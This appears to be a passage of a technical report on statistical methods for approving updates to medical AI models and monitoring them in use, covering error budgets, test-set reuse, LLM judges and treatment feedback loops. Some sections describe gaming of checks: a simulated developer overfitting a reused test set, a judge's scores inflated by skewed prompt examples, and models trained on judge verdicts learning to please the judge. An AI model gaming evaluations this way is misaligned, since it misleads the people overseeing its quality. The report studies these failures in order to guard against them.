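Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times with five-point margins. In the first, the manufacturer kept submitting updates that made the trade-off described above, lowering one measure by half the margin and raising the other by a quarter of it. In another, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. In a third, the manufacturer retrained the same simple model on a growing set of patient data, so most updates helped. The table gives the sensitivity of the approved model.

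| Each candidate is compared with | Steady decline: final version | Rise and fall: final version | Growing data: average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (every update approved) | No better than chance | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
| First version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| All approved versions, with an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |

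When quality declined steadily, comparing each candidate with the last version led to bio-creep, and sensitivity fell by about seven points. Comparing with the first version prevented this but did badly when quality rose and then fell. The first version had a sensitivity of only 69.7%, so once the model had improved to about 80%, a much worse candidate could easily beat the first version. Only the policy with the error budget did well in both cases.

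These results also show a weakness in the FDA's advice to compare each candidate with the original and the last modified version. A model that improves from 70% to 80% after release could then lose most of that gain through a series of small trade-offs, with each new version acceptable relative to the last and still better than the original. Comparing each candidate with every approved version, or with the best one so far, would prevent this.

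Strict control delays good updates. In the growing-data simulation, the policy with the error budget used about three versions over 40 rounds, including the original, compared with 39 for the policy that approved everything. Their final versions had almost the same sensitivity, 95.2% and 95.8%, but average sensitivity over the run was 82.5% with the error budget and 92.2% with every update approved. In a hospital with 460 deteriorations a year, the error-budget policy would miss about 45 more patients a year. Feng and colleagues conclude that error control does not substantially reduce the approval of good updates. That is fair if the alternative is another kind of test, since testing each update against the last version gave an average of 84.0%. Testing at all caused most of the delay, and the error budget lowered average sensitivity by only another 1.5 points.

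The simulation probably exaggerates how much a delay would harm a mature product. The simulated model began with only 20 training examples and a sensitivity of 57.4%, so each early update could improve it substantially. Delaying updates by a few months would sacrifice much less improvement in a ward model that already catches 90% of deteriorating patients.

No policy in the study could both keep errors low indefinitely and approve good updates quickly. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between. The error budget would then reset after each review.

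### Reusing the same test records

All these policies need new labelled data for each round. The hypothetical hospital sees only about 38 deteriorations a month, so its provider will be tempted to test every candidate on one large set of stored records. The first result on those records is reliable. If the developer then uses it to design the next candidate, that candidate depends partly on chance patterns in those records, and a high score may reflect those patterns instead of real quality.

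Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how much reusing a test set can inflate a model's score. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random measurements and a label chosen by coin flip, so no model could be expected to predict the labels of new records with more than 50% accuracy. They split the records equally into training and test sets. A simulated analyst looked for measurements that correlated with the label in both sets and combined the 500 strongest into a model. It scored over 63% on the test set and about 50% on new data. The test score was inflated because the analyst had used the test set to choose the measurements, and their small chance correlations with the label added up.

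Their remedy, the reusable holdout, puts an algorithm between the developer and the test records. When the developer asks how accurate a model is, the algorithm computes its accuracy on both the training and test records. If the two figures are close, it returns the training figure, so the developer learns only that they roughly agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, the algorithm returns the test figure with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. Because the answers reveal so little about the test records, the number of questions the algorithm can answer grows exponentially with the size of the test set, provided that few of the answers reveal overfitting. In the coin-flip experiment it prevented the false 63% result, although Dwork and colleagues used looser settings than their proof requires.

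Medical test sets are often too small for guarantees of this kind. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues, a team that included four FDA scientists, therefore limited feedback to one bit per candidate, so the developer learns only whether it passed. Even this reveals some information about the test data, because the developer can respond differently to a pass and a failure. With 15 candidates, the possible sequences of passes and failures lead to 32,767 different tests. Dividing a 10% error budget equally among them would leave about 0.0003% for each, and hardly any candidate could meet that standard.

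They made better use of the budget by moving each passing candidate's share to later tests. This is safe because the guarantee concerns the chance of making at least one bad approval. If the approval was right, no error has occurred, and if it was wrong, the run already counts as a failure, so later errors don't change the result. They gained more by allowing for the similarity between successive versions. Their most effective method also has the developer describe in advance how it expects to update the model, and candidates that stay close to this plan need less correction.

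To test the protection, Feng and colleagues simulated a developer who tried to overfit a test set of 100 records. The original model was already the best possible, so all 50 proposed changes were bad. Reusing the test set with pass-or-fail feedback but no correction for repeated tests led to at least one bad approval in 75% of runs. By the end, the model appeared in testing to have become better at ranking patients by risk, but it had become worse. The corrected methods kept the chance of any bad approval to about 10%, as intended.

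A second simulation, with 800 test records and mostly helpful updates, measured how many good updates each method approved. Out of 15 possible tests, dividing the budget equally led to an average of two approvals, recycling alone to 4.5, and the method with the advance plan to 5.5. The methods ranked in the same order on real intensive-care records, where the task was to predict dangerously low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead, but the differences were smaller.

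*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to systems that choose among several candidates in each round. Choosing the highest scorer adds another error, because that candidate is often the one that was luckiest on the test set. The paper's method, REUSE, divides one error budget among all possible histories of approvals and refusals. In the experiment, a language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that classified forest cover. Each run lasted 200 rounds and used a test set of 2,000 examples. When the system always adopted the candidate with the largest measured gain, it made about 13 changes per run, and nearly 20% of them brought no real improvement. With REUSE, it made about three changes per run, all of them real improvements.

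However, the final programs were almost equally accurate, with a gain of 7.04 points from always adopting the top scorer and 7.02 from REUSE. The reused test set overstated the top scorer's total gain by only 0.43 points. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that other studies have also often found less overfitting in practice than the worst-case theory predicts. Reuse may therefore do little harm for an honest provider with a large test set, whereas the 75% failure rate came from a developer trying to cheat on a small one.

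A regulator can't assume that a provider is honest, or know how many candidate updates it tried privately before submitting one. The guarantees from pass-or-fail feedback require that developers never see the scores. A provider that tests its own updates would have to hide the test records from its developers, and an outsider would have to trust that it had done so. If an independent body held the records and returned only the decision, the guarantee would be much easier to check.

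### Fresh simulated data for every version

A provider could avoid reusing test data altogether if new data were very easy to produce. Sun and colleagues take this approach for AI analysts, systems that analyse data and draw a conclusion, such as whether a drug product is equivalent to an existing one. They control false positives, such as a finding of equivalence when the products differ. Their method, continual validation, tests every proposed version on newly simulated studies in which the correct answer is known to be negative.

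The validator freezes the proposed version so that it cannot change in response to the test. It then simulates new studies for a set of scenarios that differ in features such as the number of volunteers and how many drop out. It runs the frozen version on these studies and calculates an upper limit on its false-positive rate in each scenario. The version goes into use only if every limit is at or below a fixed level. In the experiments this level was 4.52%, slightly under the overall target of 5%.

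The upper limits could themselves be wrong by chance, so the validator gives each update a share of an error budget, with the share for update r proportional to 1/r². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64, so the total stays finite even if the updates never stop. In the experiments, the total risk was 0.5%, with 0.1% set aside for checking the reference analysis. Of the remainder, the first update got about 0.24% and the tenth about 0.0024%.

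Sun and colleagues prove that there is at most a 0.5% chance of ever deploying a version whose false-positive rate exceeds the fixed level in any tested scenario. This holds for any number of updates, however the developer chooses them. Bio-creep cannot occur within those scenarios, because every version must meet the same absolute standard, not just come close to its predecessor.

A shrinking budget would soon block good updates if the amount of data stayed the same. Simulation avoids this because the validator can generate more studies, and the number it needs grows only with the logarithm of the update number. If a version's true false-positive rate is one percentage point below the fixed level and there are only a few scenarios, their formula requires about 24,000 simulated studies per scenario at the first update and about 58,000 at the hundredth. A hospital with 460 deteriorations a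 year would take decades to observe that many real cases.

In the experiments, the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as developer and proposed ten updates in each of 20 runs to make two analysts better at detecting real effects. One analyst assessed whether drug products were equivalent, and the other decided whether an online shop should launch a new feature. Without validation, the false-positive rate reached 0.098 for the drug analyst and 0.183 for the shop analyst. With continual validation, it never exceeded 0.045 and 0.044, respectively, and the final versions were 82% and 96% as able to detect real effects as those an ideal selector of valid updates would have produced.

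One rejected update shows why the checks were necessary. The developer proposed looking at the shop's results every day instead of waiting until day 14. This raised the false-positive rate to 0.17, because each extra look was another opportunity to mistake random variation for a real effect. After the validator rejected the update, the developer wrote a new rule that allowed an early launch only on very strong evidence. The final version in that run had a false-positive rate of 0.043.

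A gate that checked only whether an update made the analyst better at detecting real effects did worse. The shop analyst's false-positive rate reached 0.817, because an analyst that launches nearly every feature will catch nearly all the good ones. A fixed set of simulated studies worked for the shop analyst but let the drug analyst exceed 5% in a fifth of runs, because some harmful updates caused errors only in situations the set did not include.

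The guarantee covers only the scenarios in the simulation. Sun and colleagues tested the drug analyst on 690 other scenarios, and its false-positive rate was at or below 5% in at least 666 of them. The highest rate was 5.8%, when volunteers' responses influenced whether they dropped out. This is encouraging, but the 690 scenarios were also simulated. Applying the method to the ward model would require a realistic simulation of patients and of how nurses respond to alerts, and a mistake in that simulation would affect every test in the same way. The method also requires each version to stay frozen while in use, so it cannot cover a system whose parameters change after every interaction.

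*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) applies the same budget schedule to tests on live inputs. The tests are anytime-valid, meaning they stay reliable however often someone checks the results. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, no test in an unlimited series gives a wrong verdict. Balachandran describes this as ruling out bio-creep, but each verdict shows only that a candidate is within a stated tolerance of its predecessor. With a two-point tolerance, the ward model could still fall from 90% to nearly 70% over ten updates, even if every verdict were correct. A provider would also need to compare candidates with a fixed version or a fixed standard.

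*BRIDGE* (2026) is one of several recent update gates that researchers have tried on recorded data. It guarantees a limit on the share of false improvements across many tasks. A hospital using a single model needs a different guarantee, one that limits the errors in that model's own series of updates.

### When patients change and outcomes mislead

The 2019 approval policies assume that if one version is better than another today, it will still be better next month. Feng and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails by simulating candidates that were worse than the approved version on average but better at certain times. The policy with the error budget approved some of these candidates while they looked good, and sensitivity ended at 63%, compared with 77% if the original version had been kept throughout. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking of versions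 is reasonably stable before using their policies, although a hospital may only discover a change in ranking after it has happened.

A later paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020), offers a partial solution. Its method runs several approval strategies side by side, from very cautious to very permissive, and gives more weight to those that have recently worked well. The system may also abstain, meaning that it makes no prediction and incurs a fixed penalty. On the ward, this would mean showing no risk score and leaving staff to rely on their usual observations. One of the strategies always abstains, which limits the damage from the others.

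The resulting guarantee limits average loss, a measure of prediction error that includes a penalty for abstaining. Average loss can't exceed that penalty by more than a chosen margin if the patient population changes by no more than a known amount each round. In the simulations the margin was 60% of the penalty, which is a loose limit. The guarantee also allows a bad month if other months make up for it, whereas the bad approval count includes each bad version as an error.

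In simulations with stable and changing populations, the version of this method with 12 strategies always matched or beat the best fixed strategy. The advantage was less clear on real data. Feng used ten years of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital to predict deaths, retraining the model every quarter. The average loss was about 0.08 with this method and 0.075 with blind approval, which accepts every update. Blind approval did best because the population changed slowly and retraining usually helped, but nobody could have known that in advance. The method gradually shifted its weight towards blind approval while keeping the option to abstain.

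Another approach is to adjust the existing model's risk estimates as conditions change. Frequent updating can overfit the model to recent data, so *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2021) studies ways to make these adjustments with performance guarantees.

These methods for changing populations still need trustworthy outcome data. Feng assumes that every monitored case has a correct label, and the 2019 paper warns that a test result may change how doctors treat a patient, making the true outcome impossible to observe. In the earlier example, 100 patients were on course to deteriorate, but treatment after alerts reduced the number of recorded deteriorations to 55. The ward model had flagged 45 of those 55, or 82%.

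Now suppose a candidate processes the records of the same 100 patients in shadow running. It flags all ten that the incumbent missed but misses 16 of the 90 that the incumbent flagged, so its true sensitivity is 84%, six points below the incumbent's. But treatment rescued about half of those 16, so only eight appear in the records as deteriorations. The candidate therefore appears to have caught 47 of 55 deteriorations, or 85%, and to be better than the incumbent. An error budget does not protect against this mistake, because it comes from the recorded outcomes rather than from chance. More records would make the gate more likely to approve the worse model.

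## Statistical methods for measuring the quality of live outputs

An update gate tests a candidate version on records that the hospital already has. Once a version is in use, the hospital also needs to know how well it works on new patients. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after release.

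### Changed inputs and worse outputs

Dolin and colleagues separate two tests. One compares the patients the model sees now with those in earlier data. The other compares the model's accuracy in the two periods and raises an alarm if accuracy has dropped by more than a set tolerance. The first can run immediately, but the second needs ground truth. Naveed and colleagues note that ground truth is often unavailable while a system is running, so drift serves as a proxy for performance.

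The proxy is unreliable because a large change in the inputs may do little harm. Suppose the ward model catches 94% of deteriorations in patients under 70 and 84% in older patients, and 60% of deteriorations occur in the younger group. Its overall sensitivity is 90%. If a hard winter reverses the proportions, sensitivity falls only to 88%, although a test of the inputs would detect a large change. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, call a shift benign if it raises the error rate by less than an agreed amount. They tested a model that reads handwritten digits on distorted images. Moving the digit within the image consistently pushed the error rate past their ten-point limit, even though people can still read it easily, but blurring the digits or drawing zigzags over them did not.

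Outputs can also get worse while the inputs stay the same, because of concept drift or a bad update. A test of the inputs gives the same result whichever version of the model is running, so it cannot detect a bad update.

Dolin and colleagues suggest testing for changed data first, and for worse performance only if the data have changed. This saves effort with a locked model, but it could miss an update that makes a learning model worse even if the data have not changed. They are sceptical of continuous learning, objecting that it needs frequent ground truth, that changing parameters make a failure hard to trace, and that updates can follow random fluctuations and lower accuracy without anyone noticing. If a hospital uses a learning system anyway, these are good reasons to test its performance all the time.

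An average can also hide worse performance for one group if performance improves for another. Dolin and colleagues therefore propose a further test, which checks whether the model's errors now fall on different kinds of patients. It can raise an alarm even when overall accuracy has not changed.

### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if someone looks at the data once, at a sample size fixed in advance. People monitoring a live system are often tempted to look every week. With ten evenly spaced looks at a growing set of records, an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. That is lower than the 40% for ten unrelated tests, because each look includes the records from earlier looks, but the chance rises with further looks and approaches 100% if monitoring never stops.

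Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated this on a simulated stream of data whose true average never changed. An ordinary bound with a 10% error rate stayed within that rate when they computed it once, but the error rate quickly passed 10% when they recomputed the bound as data arrived.

The hospital could divide its 5% among all future looks, using a shrinking error budget like those that cover an unlimited series of updates. This is valid but inefficient because it ignores the overlap between looks. In the simulations, it gave looser bounds than methods designed for continuous monitoring, which means it would raise alarms later.

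### A bound that holds at every check

One way to build an anytime-valid test, which stays reliable however often people check the results, is to treat it as a bet. To test the claim that the ward model misses at most 10% of deteriorations, an imaginary gambler starts with £1 and bets against the claim at every deterioration. The gambler's money doubles with each miss and shrinks by a ninth with each catch. If the model misses exactly 10%, the gambler breaks even on average, because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. If it misses fewer, the gambler loses money on average.

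If the claim is true, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches £20 is at most one in 20, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. The hospital can therefore check after every patient and raise an alarm at £20, with no more than a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. The hospital can also find a lower bound on the true miss rate by running the same bet against every possible rate. The bound is the lowest rate for which the gambler's money has never reached £20.

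The drawback is that this method can take months. If the model really misses 20%, the gambler needs about 70 deteriorations to reach £20, or nearly two months at this hospital. If it misses 15%, even the best choice of stakes needs about 245 deteriorations, or more than six months.

In practice nobody knows the original error rate exactly either. Podkopaev and Ramdas deal with this in four steps:

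1. Choose a score between 0 and 1 for each output, such as 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and a tolerance, such as five points.
2. Score the model on a fixed set of labelled records from before release, and add a margin for chance. The result is an upper bound on the original error rate.
3. As outcomes arrive, calculate an anytime-valid lower bound on the error rate in use.
4. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

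The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the chances that each bound is wrong. In the simulations, 1,000 earlier records gave a margin of about 2.5 points. With a measured error rate of 10% and a tolerance of five points, the alarm would then sound only when the lower bound passed 17.5%, so a real rise to 17% might never trigger it. For the ward model's miss rate, all 1,000 records would have to be of deteriorations, which would take this hospital more than two years to collect.

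The betting version assumes that the error rate in use is constant. For a rate that drifts, Podkopaev and Ramdas instead bound the average error rate since monitoring began. A long good period can hide a recent decline in this average. After 500 cases with 10% errors and 100 with 20%, it is only 11.7%. A hospital can avoid this by starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This replaces the lifetime guarantee with a weaker one. If each test has a 0.1% error rate, false alarms come at least 1,000 cases apart on average. For a related method, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that the alarm comes sooner when a change harms the model more.

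Podkopaev and Ramdas state their guarantee for one fixed model. When the ward model is retrained each month, the hospital can restart the test with each version, but each test then covers only about 38 deteriorations. Sensitivity would have to fall from 90% to about 76% before the test would typically detect the drop within the month. The hospital can instead keep the test running across updates, as long as it freezes each version before the cases that count towards that version's score. The bound then applies to the average over all versions.

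### Correcting a model judge with human checks

No later outcome shows whether the ward model's written reasons were good, and clinicians don't have time to check them all. An option that takes less of their time is a model judge, a language model instructed to pass or fail each output.

Judges are biased, and small changes to their instructions can greatly affect the scores they give. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept a set of answers fixed and changed only the mix of passes and fails among the examples in the judge's instructions. When most of the examples were passes, measured accuracy on one benchmark rose by 26.8 points, but the judge's agreement with people did not improve. An equal skew towards fails had no such effect. A provider could therefore report a large improvement without changing any outputs. Balancing the examples removes the inflation, but the judge's individual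 verdicts remain unreliable.

Prediction-powered inference estimates an automated judge's bias by comparing its verdicts with human ones, then corrects for it. Suppose the judge passes 92% of 10,000 written reasons. Clinicians then check a separate random sample of 400. The judge passes 91% of these, but the clinicians pass only 85%, so the judge overstates the pass rate by six points. Subtracting six points from 92% gives a corrected estimate of 86%.

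The margin of error depends mostly on how often the judge and the clinicians disagree. Suppose they disagree on 40 of the 400 reasons, with the judge too generous on 32 and too harsh on eight. A variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) then gives a 95% margin of about 3.1 points. The clinicians' 400 verdicts alone would give 85% with a margin of 3.5 points, so adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts narrows the margin by less than half a point. If they disagreed on 20% of the reasons, the margin would be 4.4 points, and the hospital would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge.

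A refinement called power tuning gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are uninformative. With enough human labels, this makes the estimate at least as precise as one from the human sample alone. Collecting more verdicts from the judge barely narrows the margin of error. To narrow it to one percentage point at 10% disagreement, clinicians would have to check about 5,200 reasons.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) ran nine corrected tests in about 3.7 million simulated trials, and their error rates stayed on target even when several kinds of judge bias combined. It also cites evidence that the correction works poorly, sometimes worse than ignoring the judge, when very few human labels are available. Its software does not report results with fewer than 15 labels, which is a bare minimum, since 15 labels in the ward example would leave a margin of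 roughly 16 points. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extended the correction to search results, where people rate single documents but the quality score applies to a whole query, and checked it in a live comparison of two systems.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combined this correction with the anytime-valid bound. At each step, the monitor received one correct answer and 15 outputs that only a judge had marked. In one experiment, a small question-answering model received harder questions from step 200, and its average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with about 530 when the monitor used only the correct answers. Better judges led to earlier alarms, on average at step 509 with the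 weakest judge and step 450 with the strongest.

The improvement is modest, and human labels are still the bottleneck. Even with the judge, the monitor needed about 220 more correct answers to raise the alarm after the limit had been passed, and the experiments generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. In an image experiment, a method that used no correct answers never raised the alarm.

### A new human sample for each version

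The six-point correction measures how far the judge's pass rate exceeded the clinicians' for one version's reasons. A retrained version may make different mistakes. Suppose the new version writes more fluently, so that the judge passes 96% of its reasons, but clinicians would pass only 83%. Subtracting the same six points gives 90%, an apparent gain of four points, when quality has fallen by three. The risk is greatest when the provider uses the judge's verdicts in training, because the model then learns to produce whatever the judge passes, including reasons the judge should have failed.

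*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) offers a partial counterargument. Its correction remains valid when the outputs under test differ from those that people checked, provided, broadly, that the judge still passes the same share of good outputs and the same share of bad ones. This assumption is plausible if next month's reasons only include more bad ones of a familiar kind, but much less so after an update that changes what a bad reason looks like. The hospital can't confirm the assumption without checking some new reasons by hand. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* likewise recommends validating a judge against human judgments on each new kind of data.

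Checking 400 reasons at a minute each takes clinicians nearly seven hours, which a hospital could manage once a month. A provider that released a version every five hours would need about 700,000 checks a year to do the same for each version. It could spread a smaller sample across many versions, but would then learn only their average quality.

### When an alert changes the outcome

Treatment after an alert lowers the ward model's measured sensitivity and can distort its measured precision (the share of alerts that are correct) even more. For example, if 60 of the 100 highest-scoring patients would deteriorate without extra treatment, and treatment prevents 30 of those cases, measured precision is 30% instead of 60%.

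After retraining on these records, the next version gives such patients a risk of 30%. If the hospital alerts staff only above 40%, the alerts stop. The patients then go untreated, 60% of them deteriorate, and a later retraining brings the alerts back. EU law requires providers to reduce feedback loops of this general kind, which they can do only after detecting them.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) analysed the general case, in which a new score replaces one that already guides treatment and its predicted risks no longer match patients' true risks. *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) simulated the effect with 130,000 critical care admissions at two US institutions, using models that predicted acute kidney injury and death.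 The simulations covered a model retrained after use, a new model built after another was already in use, and two models running at once. Using the models could damage their own later performance and each other's. A hospital that buys a kidney model may therefore make its mortality model worse, even if it leaves the mortality model unchanged.

A wrong prediction can also make itself come true. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, considered a model that wrongly predicts a patient will die. If doctors trust it and switch to palliative care, the patient may die, and the error enters the training data as a correct prediction. They simulated this on the records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays. At first, the model wrongly predicted death for 20% of the patients who would survive, and when doctors always followed its predictions, that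 share kept rising with each update.

In one of these simulations, the usual measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk remained stable while false alarms multiplied. All the patients' scores had drifted upwards, so their order hardly changed but more of them crossed the threshold. Monitoring only the ranking would have missed the decline. A model updated yearly did better than one left unchanged after 1997 when there was no feedback, but worse when there was. False alarms grew fastest when each update used only the newest data, and more slowly when doctors sometimes overruled the model.

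*Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) found that developers could slow a model's decline by using a simpler model or by starting with a threshold that raised fewer false alarms. Frequent updates did more harm than occasional ones only if the developer discarded old data. The paper also warned that a declining model can appear to improve, because its errors have become the recorded outcomes used to score it. Shadow running cannot reveal this problem beforehand.

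These are worst-case results, because the 2022 study assumed that every false alarm came true. It explicitly excluded correct alerts that prevent the outcome, which need different methods. The ward model is exposed to both loops. Its definition of deterioration includes a move to intensive care, and a cautious doctor might transfer a stable patient because of an alert. If that happened to ten of the 40 patients who were never in danger, the records would show 40 deteriorations among the 100 and a precision of 40%. The two errors partly cancel in the average, but the model still learns from incorrect outcomes in both groups.

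Similar loops occur outside medicine. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studied image and language models that retrain on data containing their own earlier outputs. Retraining could make the models more useful while amplifying their biases, so a rising quality score does not rule out a loop.

### Choosing what to monitor

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, argue that a monitor should estimate what would happen to a patient under a specified treatment. Their example is an evolving model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. Doctors can choose whether to book a follow-up appointment within five days. If they book follow-ups mainly for patients with high predicted risks, the recorded precision is too low, and the model's low-risk predictions look more reliable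 than they are.

The study compared three criteria. The first requires the model's predictions of return and of no return to be right often enough on average. The second requires this within each of several named groups. The third and strictest requires that the predicted risk not be too extreme for any kind of patient. The study tested each criterion with ordinary records and with data in which chance partly determined the treatment. It also included a naive monitor that ignored treatment.

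In the simulations, the risk of returning to hospital suddenly rose after 500 patients. Across 12 variations, the naive monitor was the fastest to detect the change when it affected everyone, but among the slowest in some other cases. Its speed when everyone was affected was partly due to recorded precision having already dropped as soon as doctors began using the model. Among the methods that accounted for treatment, the third criterion was consistently the best at detecting the change. However, its alarms are harder to interpret, because they may mean either that the model has declined or that its risk estimates were never accurate for some small group.

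### Withheld alerts, adjustment and proxies

Withholding some alerts at random is the most direct way to learn what happens without them. If ten of the 100 high-scoring patients had their alerts hidden, about six would deteriorate, which would reveal the true rate of 60%, but those six would go without help. The ward model raises about 2,000 alerts a year, of which 414 are correct. Withholding a tenth would hide about 41 correct alerts, and if acting on an alert prevents deterioration in half the patients, about 20 people would deteriorate unnecessarily. In return, the hospital would know the model's precision to within about six percentage points.

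Randomising alerts is hard to justify for high-risk patients. It is easier to justify for patients near the alert threshold, where doctors are unsure whether an alert helps, but the results would then apply only to those patients. Adam and colleagues doubted in 2020 that clinics would accept randomisation at all, because doctors would lose trust in a model that treated similar patients differently. Randomisation seems more acceptable in the readmission study, where the choice was between two ordinary ways of discharging a patient. Even there, it sped up detection only when the change affected patients who received follow-up, the less common option. It slowed detection when the change affected the other patients, because it left fewer patients in that group.

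Adjustment for treatment uses existing variation in which patients staff treat. Suppose staff act on 80 of the 100 alerts and are too busy for the other 20, and 12 of those 20 patients deteriorate. If the two groups are alike, each untreated patient can represent five patients, and the estimated share who would deteriorate without treatment is again 60%. If staff skipped those 20 because they looked well, perhaps only six deteriorate, and the estimate falls to 30%. The method works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the decision to treat and the outcome, which nobody can verify from the records alone.

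This kind of weighting also needs some untreated patients of every type, and these become rarer as the model gets more accurate and staff trust it more. Feng and colleagues therefore favour their third criterion when using ordinary records, because it does not use these weights, although it still assumes that the records are complete in the same sense. For a hospital that cannot randomise, the third criterion seems the most practical choice, ideally alongside a small randomised sample where withholding an alert is safe.

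A proxy outcome can be used when treatment has altered or delayed the true outcome. For example, a laboratory result from before treatment might show that a patient was already deteriorating, or a clinician might record whether an alert seemed justified. Adam and colleagues point out that seeing the prediction may bias clinicians, so they should give an opinion before and after seeing it, which is feasible only for a small random share of patients. A proxy can also become a less reliable indicator of the true outcome as practice changes. A hospital can correct for this, as it does for a model judge, by comparing the proxy with true outcomes in a random sample, but it cannot make that comparison where treatment has changed the true outcome.

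Leaving flagged patients out of the training data is a simpler defence. In the 2020 simulations, it worked almost as well as removing exactly the false labels. However, it does not measure the current version's quality, and it leaves the next version without evidence about the sickest patients. All these methods also depend on knowing whose care the model influenced. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking these patients.

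### Late and missing outcomes

Podkopaev and Ramdas' method still works when outcomes arrive late and in batches. The alarm comes later, but false alarms are no more likely. In a system that keeps learning, the version that produced an output may be replaced before the outcome arrives. If a provider released a version every five hours and outcomes took 24 hours to arrive, four or five newer versions would have been released by then. The provider must therefore record which version produced each output to assign the outcome to the right one.

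Late outcomes can also distort the score if the hospital counts them as they come in. A readmission is known on the day it happens, but the hospital can't confirm that a patient has avoided one until 30 days have passed. If 60 of 1,000 patients return in the first ten days, every known outcome at that point is a readmission. The hospital should score a group of patients only after 30 days have passed for all of them.

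Dolin and colleagues describe substituting outcomes that can be observed sooner, such as readmission within 30 days in place of readmission within 90. They also point to methods for choosing which cases to label so that a test needs fewer labels. These methods keep the test valid only because they account for how the cases were chosen, so labeling whichever records are easiest does not offer the same protection.

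Missing outcomes distort quality estimates more when the model's own output determines which ones are missing. For example, a cancer model might flag 100 of 1,000 scans. All 100 patients have a biopsy, which finds 60 cancers. Another 20 of the 900 unflagged patients also have cancer, but only 5% of the 900 have a biopsy, which finds one case. Measured sensitivity is 60 out of 61, or 98%, but true sensitivity is 60 out of 80, or 75%. Collecting more data in the same way would not correct the error. If doctors chose the 5% at random, each cancer found there could count as 20, which would bring the estimate back to 75%. That estimate would be very uncertain because it relies on a single case. If doctors chose those patients because they had symptoms, the hospital has no reliable way to estimate how many cancers the model missed.

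## Experiments on tests for model updates

An update gate, unlike monitoring, can stop a bad version before it reaches patients. Four papers from 2026 tested gates on recorded data, simulated data and trained models. One gate checks whether the update is a real improvement, another whether any loss stays within a set tolerance, a third whether the update changes anything outside its declared purpose, and the last whether it harms particular groups.

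### Updates that only look better

The simplest rule accepts any update that scores higher than the current model on validation data, which are labelled records not used in training. In *BRIDGE*, Dwi Sunaryono measured how often this rule goes wrong, using 76 real datasets or clinical tasks and 1,400 synthetic tasks, grouped into five collections. For each task, Sunaryono set aside some records solely to check whether an accepted update was really better. If it was not, it counted as a false improvement. Ties counted too, because replacing a working model has costs and risks.

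Depending on the collection, 12.5% to 25.6% of the updates that the simple rule accepted were false improvements. Of the updates that gained half a percentage point or less on validation data, 38% to 64% were no better on the new records, compared with 0% to 4% of those that gained more than two points.

The main reason is that the developer uses the same records to choose an update and to judge it, which favours candidates that do well on those records by chance. In Sunaryono's main experiments, the developer had 173 candidates, which were different decision thresholds and different mixtures of the incumbent with two other kinds of model.

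Sunaryono's gate works in four steps:

1. Split 1,800 labelled records into three equal parts.
2. Choose the best change on two parts and compare it with the incumbent on the third. Repeat until each part has served once as the test, so that no record judges a change it helped to choose.
3. Pool the three comparisons and redraw the pooled results at random 20,000 times, which shows how much the gain could vary by chance. The lower bound is the gain that 95% of the redraws exceed.
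4. Accept the update only if the lower bound is above a margin of half a point. Then choose the best change again using all 1,800 records, and deploy that one.

With this gate, false improvements fell to between 0% and 1.7% of accepted updates. Because of the last step, the deployed version can differ from the versions the gate tested, so the lower bound may not hold for that version. The evidence that the gate works comes from the records Sunaryono had set aside.

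Separating choice from judgement helped less than Sunaryono had predicted. On 11 datasets not used to design the gate, the simple rule's rate of false improvements was 19.1%. Separation alone reduced it to 10.8%, and the lower bound alone reduced it to 7.0%. The lower bound and margin together, without separation, reduced it to 2.7%, which was not significantly different from the full gate's 1.1%. Separation mattered more when there were more changes to choose from. In one collection with 11,249 possible changes, the rate was 9.2% without separation and 3.4% with it.

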